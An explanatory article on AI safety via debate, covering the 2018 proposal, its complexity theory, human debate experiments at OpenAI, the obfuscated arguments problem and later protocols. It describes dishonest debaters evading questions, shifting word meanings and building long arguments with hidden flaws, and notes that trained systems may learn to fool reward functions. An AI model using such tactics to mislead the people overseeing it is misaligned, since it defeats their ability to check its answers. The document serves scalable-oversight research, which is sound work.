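# AI safety via debate: training AI systems to argue before a human judge

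## The 2018 proposal: two AI systems argue and a human picks the winner

Debate is a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check by themselves. It belongs to scalable oversight, a family of methods that let people supervise AI systems on such questions and other tasks like them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take turns making statements to a judge, usually a human, who knows less than either of them. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system.

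The proposal depends on the honest debater, the one arguing for the correct answer, having the advantage before a human judge. If it does, a system that learns to win debates also learns to give true answers, and people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. If the dishonest debater has the advantage, the same training rewards deception.

### Tasks that people cannot judge

An AI system can learn some tasks by imitating people, such as labelling an image or steering a robot gripper to pick up a block. Most people can't demonstrate other tasks, but they can judge whether the result is good. For example, a person can't show a simulated robot how to do a backflip by controlling its joints, but can watch two attempts and say which was better. A system can learn from these comparisons.

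When a person cannot judge even the finished result, they may miss a subtle flaw in an answer, and training then rewards answers that merely look right. A second system could point out flaws, but its criticism may itself be mistaken, so someone must be able to answer the criticism, then respond to that answer, and so on. Irving and colleagues therefore proposed extending this exchange into a debate.

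"AI safety via debate" models its proposal on the board game Go. A novice who sees one move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, cannot tell whether the move is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero plays against it to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score.

### The rules, and why one line of argument is enough

The simplest version of the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
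2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum: one debater's win is the other's loss, and each maximises its own chance of winning.

The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to favour whichever debater said the most useful true thing. The debaters can be trained through self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself. After training, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer. To save human time, a second model can learn to predict the judge's verdicts and replace the judge in most training debates.

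The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing only its own). They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as ones trained without safety measures.

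The 2018 proposal gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards it. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has now changed their mind twice, and might have felt sure at each point, so the debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

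A full comparison of the two places would cover beaches, temperatures, the season, and other candidates such as Hawaii. It would form a tree in which every statement branches into all the possible replies, and the debate follows a single path through that tree. The path is informative because each debater chose its best available reply at every turn. If Alice had known a stronger objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it. So if she loses on the passport, the judge has reason to think that she would have lost on the other branches too. For the same reason, Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, since Bali only had to beat Alaska, the answer she chose. The inference depends on the debaters' skill. If Alice overlooks the best objection, the judge learns little about Bali from her defeat.

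### The complexity argument

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then asked which problems the game can settle as the debate gets longer.

Without debate, H answers the question q alone, and the problems it can solve this way form the class P. If one debater, Alice, can give H a statement x to check, the game can solve problems of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts". These form the class NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify, as with a Sudoku. If Bob can then reply with a statement y, Alice wins only if "there is an x such that for all y, H(q, x, y) accepts". Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" and moves the game up one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of statements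 can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however long the computation takes.

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under whom optimal play yields the right answer. The short proof uses a textbook result that every PSPACE problem can be written as a formula alternating between "there is" and "for all". One debater chooses values for the "there is" variables, and the other chooses values for the "for all" variables.

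By 28 November 2026, nobody had publicly settled whether P and NP, the lowest two levels of the polynomial hierarchy, are different. On that date, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that most computer scientists believe they are. If P and NP were equal, the whole hierarchy would collapse into P, and the judge could in principle work out alone anything that a debate with a fixed number of statements could settle.

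Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 7 primes up to 16, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice must split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half whose count he says is false. They repeat this on the half Bob picked until one number remains.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claim for each half | True count | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
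| 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | neither is prime | 15 |

After four halvings, the judge only has to check whether 15 is prime. It is 3 times 5, so Alice loses. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to her total, so one half's count would still be too high and Bob could pick that half each round. If she had said 6 and given the true count for each half, Bob would have had no false count to pick. For the primes up to 2^100, the same debate takes a hundred rounds, while checking every number would take more than 10^30 tests.

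*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate that leaves the judge even less work. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or names one step that does not follow. The judge checks only that step. For a computation built from a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits, of which about 20 identify the disputed gate and three give its claimed output and two inputs. The paper proves that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits a judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

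### What the theorem leaves out

Irving and colleagues call all this an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The theorem assumes that the debaters play optimally with unlimited computation and that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. The prime example depends heavily on the first assumption. To know which half of the 2^100 numbers Alice is lying about, Bob needs correct prime counts over enormous ranges. If he cannot compute them, he may fail to expose the lie. OpenAI's later experiments with human debaters ran into a version of this problem with obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that everyone knew were flawed but in which neither side could locate the flaw. Theorists have since designed protocols for debaters with limited computing power, and recent work such as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as a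 resource that the protocol should use as rarely as possible.

The simple protocol also fails for random processes. Halving works for a deterministic simulation. Alice states the result after n steps and after n/2 steps, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they dispute a single step. If every step involves chance, Alice can choose the random outcomes so that each step looks plausible while the final result is extremely improbable, and Bob can't point to a false step. The theorem holds again if the random numbers are fixed in advance as part of the question, but Irving and colleagues doubted that real systems could learn to play that version and left the problem open.

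In November 2026, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues raised a more basic objection in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. They point out that the theorem is about certifying an answer, whereas debate is meant to be a training method. A winning strategy for the honest debater may exist without any learner being able to find it. They also doubt that AI systems will outdo people by solving the hardest cases of PSPACE problems. They think AI systems are more likely to have an advantage from having learned more about the world, which is another reason to put learning at the centre.

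In their model the debaters face a series of questions and do not know in advance how the judge responds to arguments. They see the judge's verdicts but never the true answers. In one small example the first debater guesses both an answer and an argument for it, and with probability one quarter both guesses are bad. If the second debater does not challenge them, the judge accepts the wrong answer, and the first debater, having won, repeats it forever. The usual objective allows the second debater to leave the error unchallenged. Against a flawless opponent it loses every round whatever it does, so by a worst-case standard all its strategies are equally good. Counting only the losses it could have avoided fixes this example. In another example, though, competing debaters can be wrong in half of all rounds even under the improved objective, while two debaters who cooperate are wrong at most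 once.

Lechner and colleagues constructed cases in which a learner can avoid making more than d mistakes if the judge is perfect, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. In ordinary online learning, k wrong labels lead to only about k mistakes plus a smaller term. These are worst cases and do not predict how a large language model would behave in training, but they show that the PSPACE theorem alone guarantees nothing about what a system learns.

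### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The only formal experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw just a few pixels, while the debaters saw the whole image. Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar, although the proposed game doesn't require anyone to lie. The debaters took turns revealing one pixel of the digit, up to four or six in total. They could choose which pixels to show but could not misreport them.

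The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when shown six random pixels and 48.2% when shown four. When the debaters chose the pixels, and the liar had to commit in advance to one false digit, the correct answer won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. These figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7% when the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge named any wrong digit.

The lower pair is arguably the fairer comparison with random pixels, since the judge was still choosing among all ten digits. Under commitment, the judge compared only two (although the liar got credit if any of the nine possible lies succeeded). But the proposed game includes commitment, and the size of the drop without it suggests how much the result depends on it. The order of play also mattered. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest player won 68.4% of games when moving second and 51.0%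 when moving first. A search procedure, not a trained debater, picked each pixel by running 10,000 trial continuations against the judge itself. The result therefore concerns near-optimal play, and the experiment did not test whether training would produce it.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) generalizes the pixel game. The world is a list of features, each debater may reveal N of them, and the judge updates correctly on what it sees. If the answer depends on no more than N features, the honest debater can reveal them all and win. With just one more relevant feature, the outcome can be as wrong as possible. Some questions put the honest debater at a disadvantage. To prove that every item on a long list is in order, for example, the honest debater must show each one, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. For other questions, any single unseen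 feature could reverse the answer, so the judge either stays undecided or changes its mind with each new statement. A dishonest debater can also waste its opponent's turns by raising unlikely problems that take time to explain away.

Kovařík and Carey's debaters could only reveal features. They could not make broader claims that they would then have to stand by, though Kovařík and Carey thought such claims were critical to debate's success. Irving and colleagues had tried claims of that kind informally by having people argue over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog. Each player could reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says a spot is the cat's green eye, and Bob says it is a blade of grass. If it were grass, there should be more green above or below it, so Bob must invent something further. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult among players who knew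 the game.

### Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling

Debate grew out of an attempt to understand another proposal, iterated amplification. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version in which a human breaks a hard question into easier subquestions, copies of the current AI system answer them, and the human uses those answers to assemble a final answer. The system then trains to produce that final answer directly. The improved system helps with the next round of questions, and the process repeats.

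In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same class of problems, PSPACE. This class can be defined by games of polynomial length, which match debate, or equivalently by recursion of polynomial depth, which matches amplification. In practice, the methods differ in who asks the questions and who answers them. In amplification, the human, or a model imitating the human, thinks up the subquestions, and an independent copy of the system answers each one. In debate, an opponent looking for the weakest point asks the questions, and a debater with a stake in the original question answers them.

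Debate and amplification both need a human who can judge well enough that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but amplification also needs that human to find the revealing questions, which may be impossible when there are very many to choose from. Debate can also take fewer steps. To find the best of a thousand vacation destinations, a judge who can compare two places needs a debate of two moves, while amplification needs about ten layers of pairwise comparison. Training the questioner as an adversary closes the gap, and Irving and colleagues suggested hybrids of this sort.

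Amplification had little more evidence behind it than debate in 2018. Christiano and colleagues tested it on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding distances in a network, and their system learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. But a hand-written program split the puzzles into smaller parts, and they noted that this didn't test whether people could split up real questions.

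Recursive reward modelling, also from 2018, keeps the human as evaluator. People first train systems that help with evaluation, then use that help to train a more capable system. To train a system that writes novels, for example, they would first train assistants to summarise plots and check the prose. The basic version has no opponent rewarded for exposing a bad summary, so an assistant's mistakes may carry over into the next system.

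### The worries of the proposal's own authors

Irving and colleagues spent much of their paper on ways debate might fail. One is belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may have to refute it with premises that the judge rejects. The paper's suggested remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training judges. Irving and colleagues added that it may be enough to know which questions people judge badly and avoid those. The theory implies that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits the method, but they could not say whether people are above that threshold.

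Many real judgements also weigh several kinds of evidence together, while a debate follows one line of argument. One debater could summarize all the evidence and let the other attack any part of the summary. This works perfectly when the parts combine by addition, as prime counts do. "AI safety via debate" leaves open whether it works for evidence that combines in more complicated ways.

Training might be unstable. Both debaters could learn to be honest, forget how to catch lies because there are none to catch, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles. The first version of AlphaGo used a pool and later versions did not, but Irving, Christiano and Amodei knew of no theory that predicts when self-play becomes stable.

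Training a system to be as convincing as possible could amount to training it to deceive. "AI safety via debate" responds mainly that the alternatives look worse. Rewarding both debaters for honesty would require a definition of honesty that nobody has, and two systems with a shared reward could agree on a consistent lie. The paper adds that systems trained by ordinary reinforcement learning already learn to fool their reward functions. To guard against manipulation of the judge, it proposes keeping statements short, so that an attempt would take several turns and the opponent could win by exposing it. This helps only if the judge believes the opponent, and researchers did not begin measuring how persuasive a dishonest debater can be until later experiments.

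## OpenAI's experiments with human debaters and the obfuscated arguments problem

When Irving, Christiano and Amodei published their proposal, no AI system could hold a serious debate in natural language, so nobody could check directly whether people would judge such debates well. Irving and Askell (2019) suggested in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that people play the two debaters as well as the judge. Such an experiment involves no machine learning and tests the part of the proposal that depends on human reasoning.

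Irving and Askell, both then at OpenAI, thought of debate as an amplifier. A judge who can check a fact but would not have known where to look reaches better answers with the debaters' help. A judge who accepts anything that confirms a prejudice does worse, because the debaters learn to supply it. They wanted social scientists to find out:

- how well an untrained person, picked at random, judges debates
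- whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones, ideally without already knowing the right answers
- whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another
- whether training makes people better judges
- which questions people judge best
- whether restricting the debaters, for example to calm factual statements, makes judging easier
- whether groups judge better than individuals

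A judge's skill has to carry over between subjects because people would use debate on questions that have no answer key, where nobody could spot a bad judge. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges", as the psychologist Philip Tetlock had done with forecasters. He had found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed accurate for years.

Irving and Askell also pointed out that such an experiment could easily mislead. It has to show that honesty is the winning strategy, but honest debaters might win only because their opponents are bad at lying. Experts usually have little practice in building a consistent false story about their subject. In one of the first informal debates at OpenAI, on a question in theoretical computer science, the only layperson in the room believed the liar. That judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater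 never noticed. In another debate, about how fast quantum computers could solve a well-known hard problem, the judge could ask questions throughout, and every judge who saw the transcript identified the honest debater. Irving and Askell did not treat these debates as data, but concluded that the rules of the debate matter a great deal.

### Physics puzzles and a 90% target

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano led the larger effort at OpenAI that followed, in the second half of 2019 and in 2020. They took most of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a glass of water, and the reader must say whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into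 that same weight of water. Two people who understood the physics debated each question, one honestly and the other dishonestly, before a judge who knew much less physics than either.

At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and workers hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judged the debates from transcripts. The team planned to compare the judges' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. But many workers rushed. The team then switched to bright, motivated judges who could question the debaters for about an hour, but the debates still did not work reliably.

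The team then dropped the baselines and set a much higher bar. Judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate, and both the experimenters and the players should feel that the dishonest side was at a basic disadvantage. This was quicker to measure than a statistical comparison and fitted the purpose better. If judges chose correctly 65% of the time against amateur liars, compared with 50% unaided, that would be a real gain, but the remaining 35% might include a dishonest strategy that a trained system would discover and use in every debate. In the 2018 theory, the honest debater can win whatever the opponent does, and the team wanted to see something like that in practice. They therefore repeatedly looked for a dishonest strategy that won and changed the rules to defeat it.

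### Evasion and structured debate

The free-text debates failed mainly because the dishonest debater evaded questions about the weak part of their argument. They could claim not to understand a question, call it badly specified, or ask a new one. They also gained an advantage by speaking first and breaking down the problem in a misleading way. Everything they said afterward could then be true, while the honest debater spent the whole debate attacking that breakdown.

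A more attentive judge would not have solved this, as Barnes explained in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, a layperson cannot know which alleged mistake to look into, but the debaters do, so the rules should draw on their knowledge.

The fix was to structure the debate. Both players state their answers at the same time, each with a few supporting claims, and then object to each other's claims. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and this repeats until the dispute is small enough for a layperson to settle. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. This narrows the dispute in the same way as the debate about counting primes, but in ordinary language, and it leaves the dishonest debater much less room to change the subject.

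### Shifting meanings and cross-examination

Splitting an argument into pieces created a new problem because each piece lost its context. In one debate, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub, and the dishonest debater argues that water will spill over the side once the air escapes. The argument has two parts: the iceberg's displacement increases, and therefore the water spills. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the first part is true, because the ice sinks lower and displaces more water as the air escapes. But the second part doesn't follow, because the air no longer takes up room below the waterline and the total displacement stays the same. If "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater defended each part with the meaning that made it true. The honest debater could not reliably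 explain the switch in 250 characters to someone who already found displacement confusing.

Barnes first considered making the debaters write down in advance every claim they might need, but there were far too many. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested questioning a version of the debater that has not seen the rest of the debate, which the team called cross-examination. When an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater. Later the opponent can ask that copy, "Does 'the iceberg' include the air?" The copy has no information about which half of the argument is under attack, so it can't choose the convenient meaning. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks the half that this answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

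In theory, cross-examination extends the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that contains PSPACE and is probably much larger. NEXP consists of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, even if the solutions are exponentially long. The proof applies the same idea as the iceberg argument, on a larger scale. Suppose two debaters disagree about a computation whose memory at any moment is too large to describe in full during the debate. The dishonest debater can describe the halfway state only vaguely, then fill in details later to protect whichever half is attacked. With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a saved copy of its opponent for any single bit of that state. If the copy answers consistently, the effect is the same as if the opponent had written out the whole computation beforehand, so the honest debater can go straight to the step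 that fails.

This result holds only if the debaters have unlimited computing power and can predict how their opponent's copies will answer. The team also thought that the game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, since a debater gains by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies. The 2018 proposal was based on the hope that debaters would be honest at equilibrium. Without an equilibrium, training could be unstable even if the rules favour the truth.

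The experiments could only imitate cross-examination, because nobody can save a copy of a person. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could rewind the debate to the point where the disputed term first appeared and continue from there. This required some good faith on both sides. In another version, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered the cross-examination question.

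*Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report, lists further fixes to the debate rules. Debaters could challenge the misleading implication of a set of true claims, and they had to stake a little of their score to choose the next topic. A scoring rule also rewarded accurate probabilities, because under a simple win-or-lose rule, a debater who says 99.99% when the truth is 98% still beats an honest opponent 98% of the time.

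### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

All of these rules assume that the honest debater can locate the flaw in a false argument. This assumption failed when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether one pipe squirts farther than another. The dishonest side argued from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure. On the honest side, Barnes was fairly sure that the conclusion was wrong, partly because it seemed to allow perpetual motion, but could not say which step failed. Under the rules, an argument counts as correct if the opponent can't show a flaw in it.

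Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In the dishonest case, both debaters know that the conclusion is false. The argument for it is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which ones. Each step sounds like something an honest expert might say, and the doubt is spread across so many steps that none stands out. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but that any particular step is probably fine.

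An honest argument can be just as long and also depend on nearly every step. Both debaters know that its conclusion is true, but the dishonest one claims that it contains a mistake that is too hard to find. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, one expert who trusts it, and another who doesn't but can't point to the mistake. Spot checks hardly help. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge checks ten at random, the chance of finding the bad step is 1%. Otherwise, the judge sees ten sound steps, as with an honest argument.

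Structured debate doesn't help if the honest debater has to guess where the error is. Narrowing 1,000 steps down to one takes about ten halvings, and the debater would guess all ten correctly in about one debate in a thousand. The debater's chances improve only if a false conclusion requires many errors. If 100 of the 1,000 steps are wrong, ten random checks find at least one error about 65% of the time.

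*Debate update* illustrates the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be the product of two primes, although nobody has published them. The honest debater says that the number has smaller factors, and supports this with a standard test for primes and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a suitable number X, and claims separately that there is no factor below X and that there is none above X. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one could find the factors by repeating the process. The dishonest debater can likewise complain that the proof about the test contains an error too hard to locate.

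The example is still out of reach for ordinary computers. Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that the record for numbers of this type was 896 bits in September 2026, while RSA-2048 has 2,048 bits. But Barnes and Christiano did not think the example would defeat debate in practice. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a huge number. If so, failing to find a mistake in the proof is much better evidence that there isn't one than failing to find a factor is that the number has none.

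The researchers were more worried about cases where the judge cannot make that comparison. As far as they could tell, someone could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and they published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no way to find the flaws without reading every step. The honest arguments were also long. Two of them had reached about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater on a single step.

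The honest debater could call the opponent's argument suspiciously convoluted, but this works only if the debater can explain the suspicion to a layperson. Someone who has solved hundreds of mechanics problems may sense that one approach will get messy without being able to give any reason except experience.

### How strong the evidence was

Irving and others had raised the general worry years earlier, since the 2018 theorem assumes unlimited computation. The new finding was that people could produce such arguments in ordinary language, about ordinary physics, and that they were hard to tell from honest ones. But Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" this. They had written a number of these arguments and judged that someone could get good at producing them with practice. They had not systematically tested whether outside physicists could find the flaws. People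 who can solve a puzzle one way often struggle to assess a different approach to it, so part of the difficulty may have come from the limits of these particular debaters.

The work also covered only a small set of questions, mostly from one book, and many of the debaters were researchers or contractors who helped design the rules. Barnes invited outsiders who knew physics well and were good at deception to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters, starting with a small pilot. The judges in that test were screened Mechanical Turk workers who had five minutes to judge the final round. But *Debate update* presents example arguments and lessons about the rules, and gives no success rate to compare with the 90% target.

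The experiments give good evidence that the obfuscated arguments problem can arise, but little evidence of how often it would arise between AI debaters, because no trained model took part. An AI system might write obfuscated arguments far more fluently than a person. It might also be better at finding their flaws, or training might teach it to reason in steps that it can later defend.

### From exponentially long arguments to MA

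Barnes and Christiano concluded that the hope of judging an enormous argument by checking one path through it had been too optimistic. They argued that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, people can trust only conclusions in the complexity class MA.

MA, short for Merlin–Arthur, is NP with random checking added. Merlin, who is very powerful but may be lying, gives Arthur a single written proof of polynomial length. Arthur has polynomial time to check it and may use random numbers, for instance to choose which parts to test. A problem is in MA if some proof convinces Arthur with high probability whenever the claim is true, and no proof is likely to convince him when it is false. Since a single debater with no opponent can already reach NP, on this view the opponent adds far less than the PSPACE and NEXP results suggested.

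Debate might still help with arguments that are too long for a person to read but small compared with the computation spent on training. But Barnes and Christiano noted that if there is enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could simply write out their full arguments and have a model trained to imitate a human checker check them.

Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions do not rest on arguments of this size. An expert can be justifiably 90% confident in a claim but unable to write out, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. The same may be true of a model that has learned a useful rule of thumb from its training data. To defend the rule in a debate, the model would have to show how well it worked across all that data, which the model no longer retains in detail. Barnes and Christiano therefore looked for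 other ways to let humans inspect this kind of learned knowledge, and did not expect another change to the debate rules to be enough.

They thought iterated amplification faces the same difficulty, even though it has no dishonest debater. A person who breaks a question into subquestions may include some that the model cannot answer reliably. The final answer can then be wrong even though nearly every part looks fine, and nobody can tell this breakdown from a good one without working through the whole tree. Shah (2021), in *Complex and subtly incorrect arguments as an obstacle to debate*, agreed that amplification was vulnerable to the problem, but was unsure how much it would matter in practice and suspected that general techniques for making AI systems robust might deal with it.

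## Debate protocols for debaters with limited computing power, and a safety case based on debate

Barnes and Christiano had concluded that debaters with realistic computing power can establish only what a person could in principle confirm by checking a complete written argument. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) worked within that limit and concluded that the person has to check only one step of the argument, if people judge consistently. They call such a debate doubly efficient because the honest debater and the judge can both do their parts with little work.

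### One disputed step

The 2018 theorem modelled the judge as an algorithm. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat human judgement as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions by rules nobody can write down. This suits questions such as whether a study has a clear methodological flaw. The debaters may also query the box, which represents their using a model to predict what a person would say. Only the judge's queries go to real people, so only those take human time.

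The protocol with cross-examination has three steps:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down all T steps, with a predicted human answer wherever the task calls for judgement.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that step and the earlier entries it relies on, and puts at most one question to a person. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

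An honest Alice wins because her record contains no wrong step. If her final answer is false, her record must contain at least one wrong step, and an honest Bob wins by doing the task himself and comparing the two records to find it. The honest debater needs only slightly more time than the task takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. An obfuscated argument can't succeed here because Bob can check every step Alice writes.

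The opponent matters more in this model than the comparison with NP suggested, because competition between two debaters still works when a computation can consult a black box. Complexity theorists know how a single untrusted prover can convince a checker who reads very little of a proof, but their theorems fail in that setting.

The number of human judgements stays fixed as T grows, but the judge must still read which step Bob disputes. In their 2026 paper on the judge's reading time, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that this kind of reading is unavoidable. If the answer depends on all n input bits, the judge must read at least about log n bits. They assumed all-powerful debaters, so their result doesn't show how much computation the debaters need.

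### When people disagree

Human judges often disagree, so the 2023 paper also covers a black box that answers yes with some probability. In its example, a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The researcher instructs the system to search the literature, discard studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics.

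Suppose Alice discards a study and estimates that 75% of people would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge shows the study to a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

If Bob doesn't object, Alice records "flawed" or "not flawed" at random. So that Alice can't pick whichever outcome suits her, she and Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1, using copies that cannot see each other's number. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result is random as long as at least one of them is honest, and Alice writes "flawed" if it is 0.75 or less.

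Alice could still shift every probability slightly in her favour. No single step would look wrong, but together the errors might change the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this risk with a number K. If no human probability shifts by more than some small amount, the probability of a final yes shifts by less than K times that amount. For example, suppose the final answer is yes only if a hundred separate judgements are all yes, and each is nearly certain to be yes. Lowering each probability by a tenth of a percentage point lowers the chance of a final yes by almost ten points, so K is about 100.

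The judge therefore has to detect errors proportional in size to 1/K. Halving the error in an estimate takes four times as many samples, so the number of human answers grows with K². With that many answers, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that percentage.

The constant in front of K² is very large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192 × d² × log 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. The proof only works with the natural logarithm, so for K = 1 the judge needs 192 × 22,500 × 4.605, or about 19.9 million, human answers on one disputed step. For K = 10, the judge needs about 2 billion. The researchers also checked the theorem in the proof-checking language Lean, using different constants, and they advise readers in doubt to trust the constants in the Lean version.

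Running a debate this way would be impractical. The theorem describes how the number of human answers scales with the length of the task, and for a given K that number is the same whether the task has a thousand steps or a trillion. But K depends on the task and can be as large as T, up to a constant factor. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

The theorem also allows for noise but not consistent mistakes. If most people miss a particular flaw, an honest Alice has to predict that they will. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether debate can still work when the black box gives wrong answers to some questions.

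### Arguments too long to write out

The main limit of doubly efficient debate is that Alice must be able to write out a record of polynomial length in which a person could judge every step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper, explains why this may be impractical. A model may have learned shortcuts from its training data for solving problems quickly, and replacing them with steps that people can judge might make the argument polynomially longer. Complexity theory usually treats polynomial growth as manageable, but if the length grows with the cube, a problem that takes the model a thousand steps would require a person to judge a billion.

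An obvious remedy is for Alice to expand only the step that Bob disputes. She writes a short record that uses her shortcuts, and Bob picks one step. She expands that step into a second record that people can judge, and Bob picks a step from that. If the short record has a thousand steps and each expands into another thousand, Alice writes about two thousand steps instead of a million.

This brings back obfuscated arguments, because Alice can now write a short record full of subproblems that neither debater can solve, and Bob can't tell which step to pick. The follow-up considers letting Bob give Alice similar problems that he has built from a known solution. If her argument relied on factoring large numbers, for instance, Bob could multiply two primes and ask her to recover them. If she couldn't, the judge would have reason to doubt her other answers. The idea works for only some kinds of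 problem.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, removed the need for Bob to find the flaw. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator:

1. Alice makes a claim and splits it into subclaims that are meant to support it.
2. Bob gives a probability that each subclaim is true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
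4. That subclaim becomes the new claim, and the process repeats until a person can judge what is left.

The possible reward grows by a fixed factor each round, so one round can outweigh all the earlier ones combined. Suppose Alice is honest and Bob gives her true claim a low probability. To stay consistent, he must also give too low a probability to at least one claim that supports it. Alice traces the error through the supporting claims until Bob answers truthfully or a person judges the last claim. Bob's earlier answers are then inconsistent with that answer or judgment, and Alice receives a reward larger than her total losses.

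Suppose Alice is lying, and her 1,000-step argument contains one error that neither debater can locate. Under the older rules, Bob had to guess where it was. Now he can call the conclusion false and give every step a 99.9% probability of being correct. Alice has to bet against one of those numbers, but she doesn't know where the error is either, so her bets earn nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can find suitable probabilities with computing power comparable to Alice's. Their proof builds these probabilities by repeatedly correcting any errors in them that Alice can detect.

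The problem arises when all 1,000 steps are correct. Bob can again give each one a 99.9% chance of being correct. If he treats the possible errors as independent, the chance that every step holds is only 37%. He can therefore doubt a true conclusion while being wrong by only 0.1 percentage points on each step, which leaves an honest Alice no sizeable error to attack.

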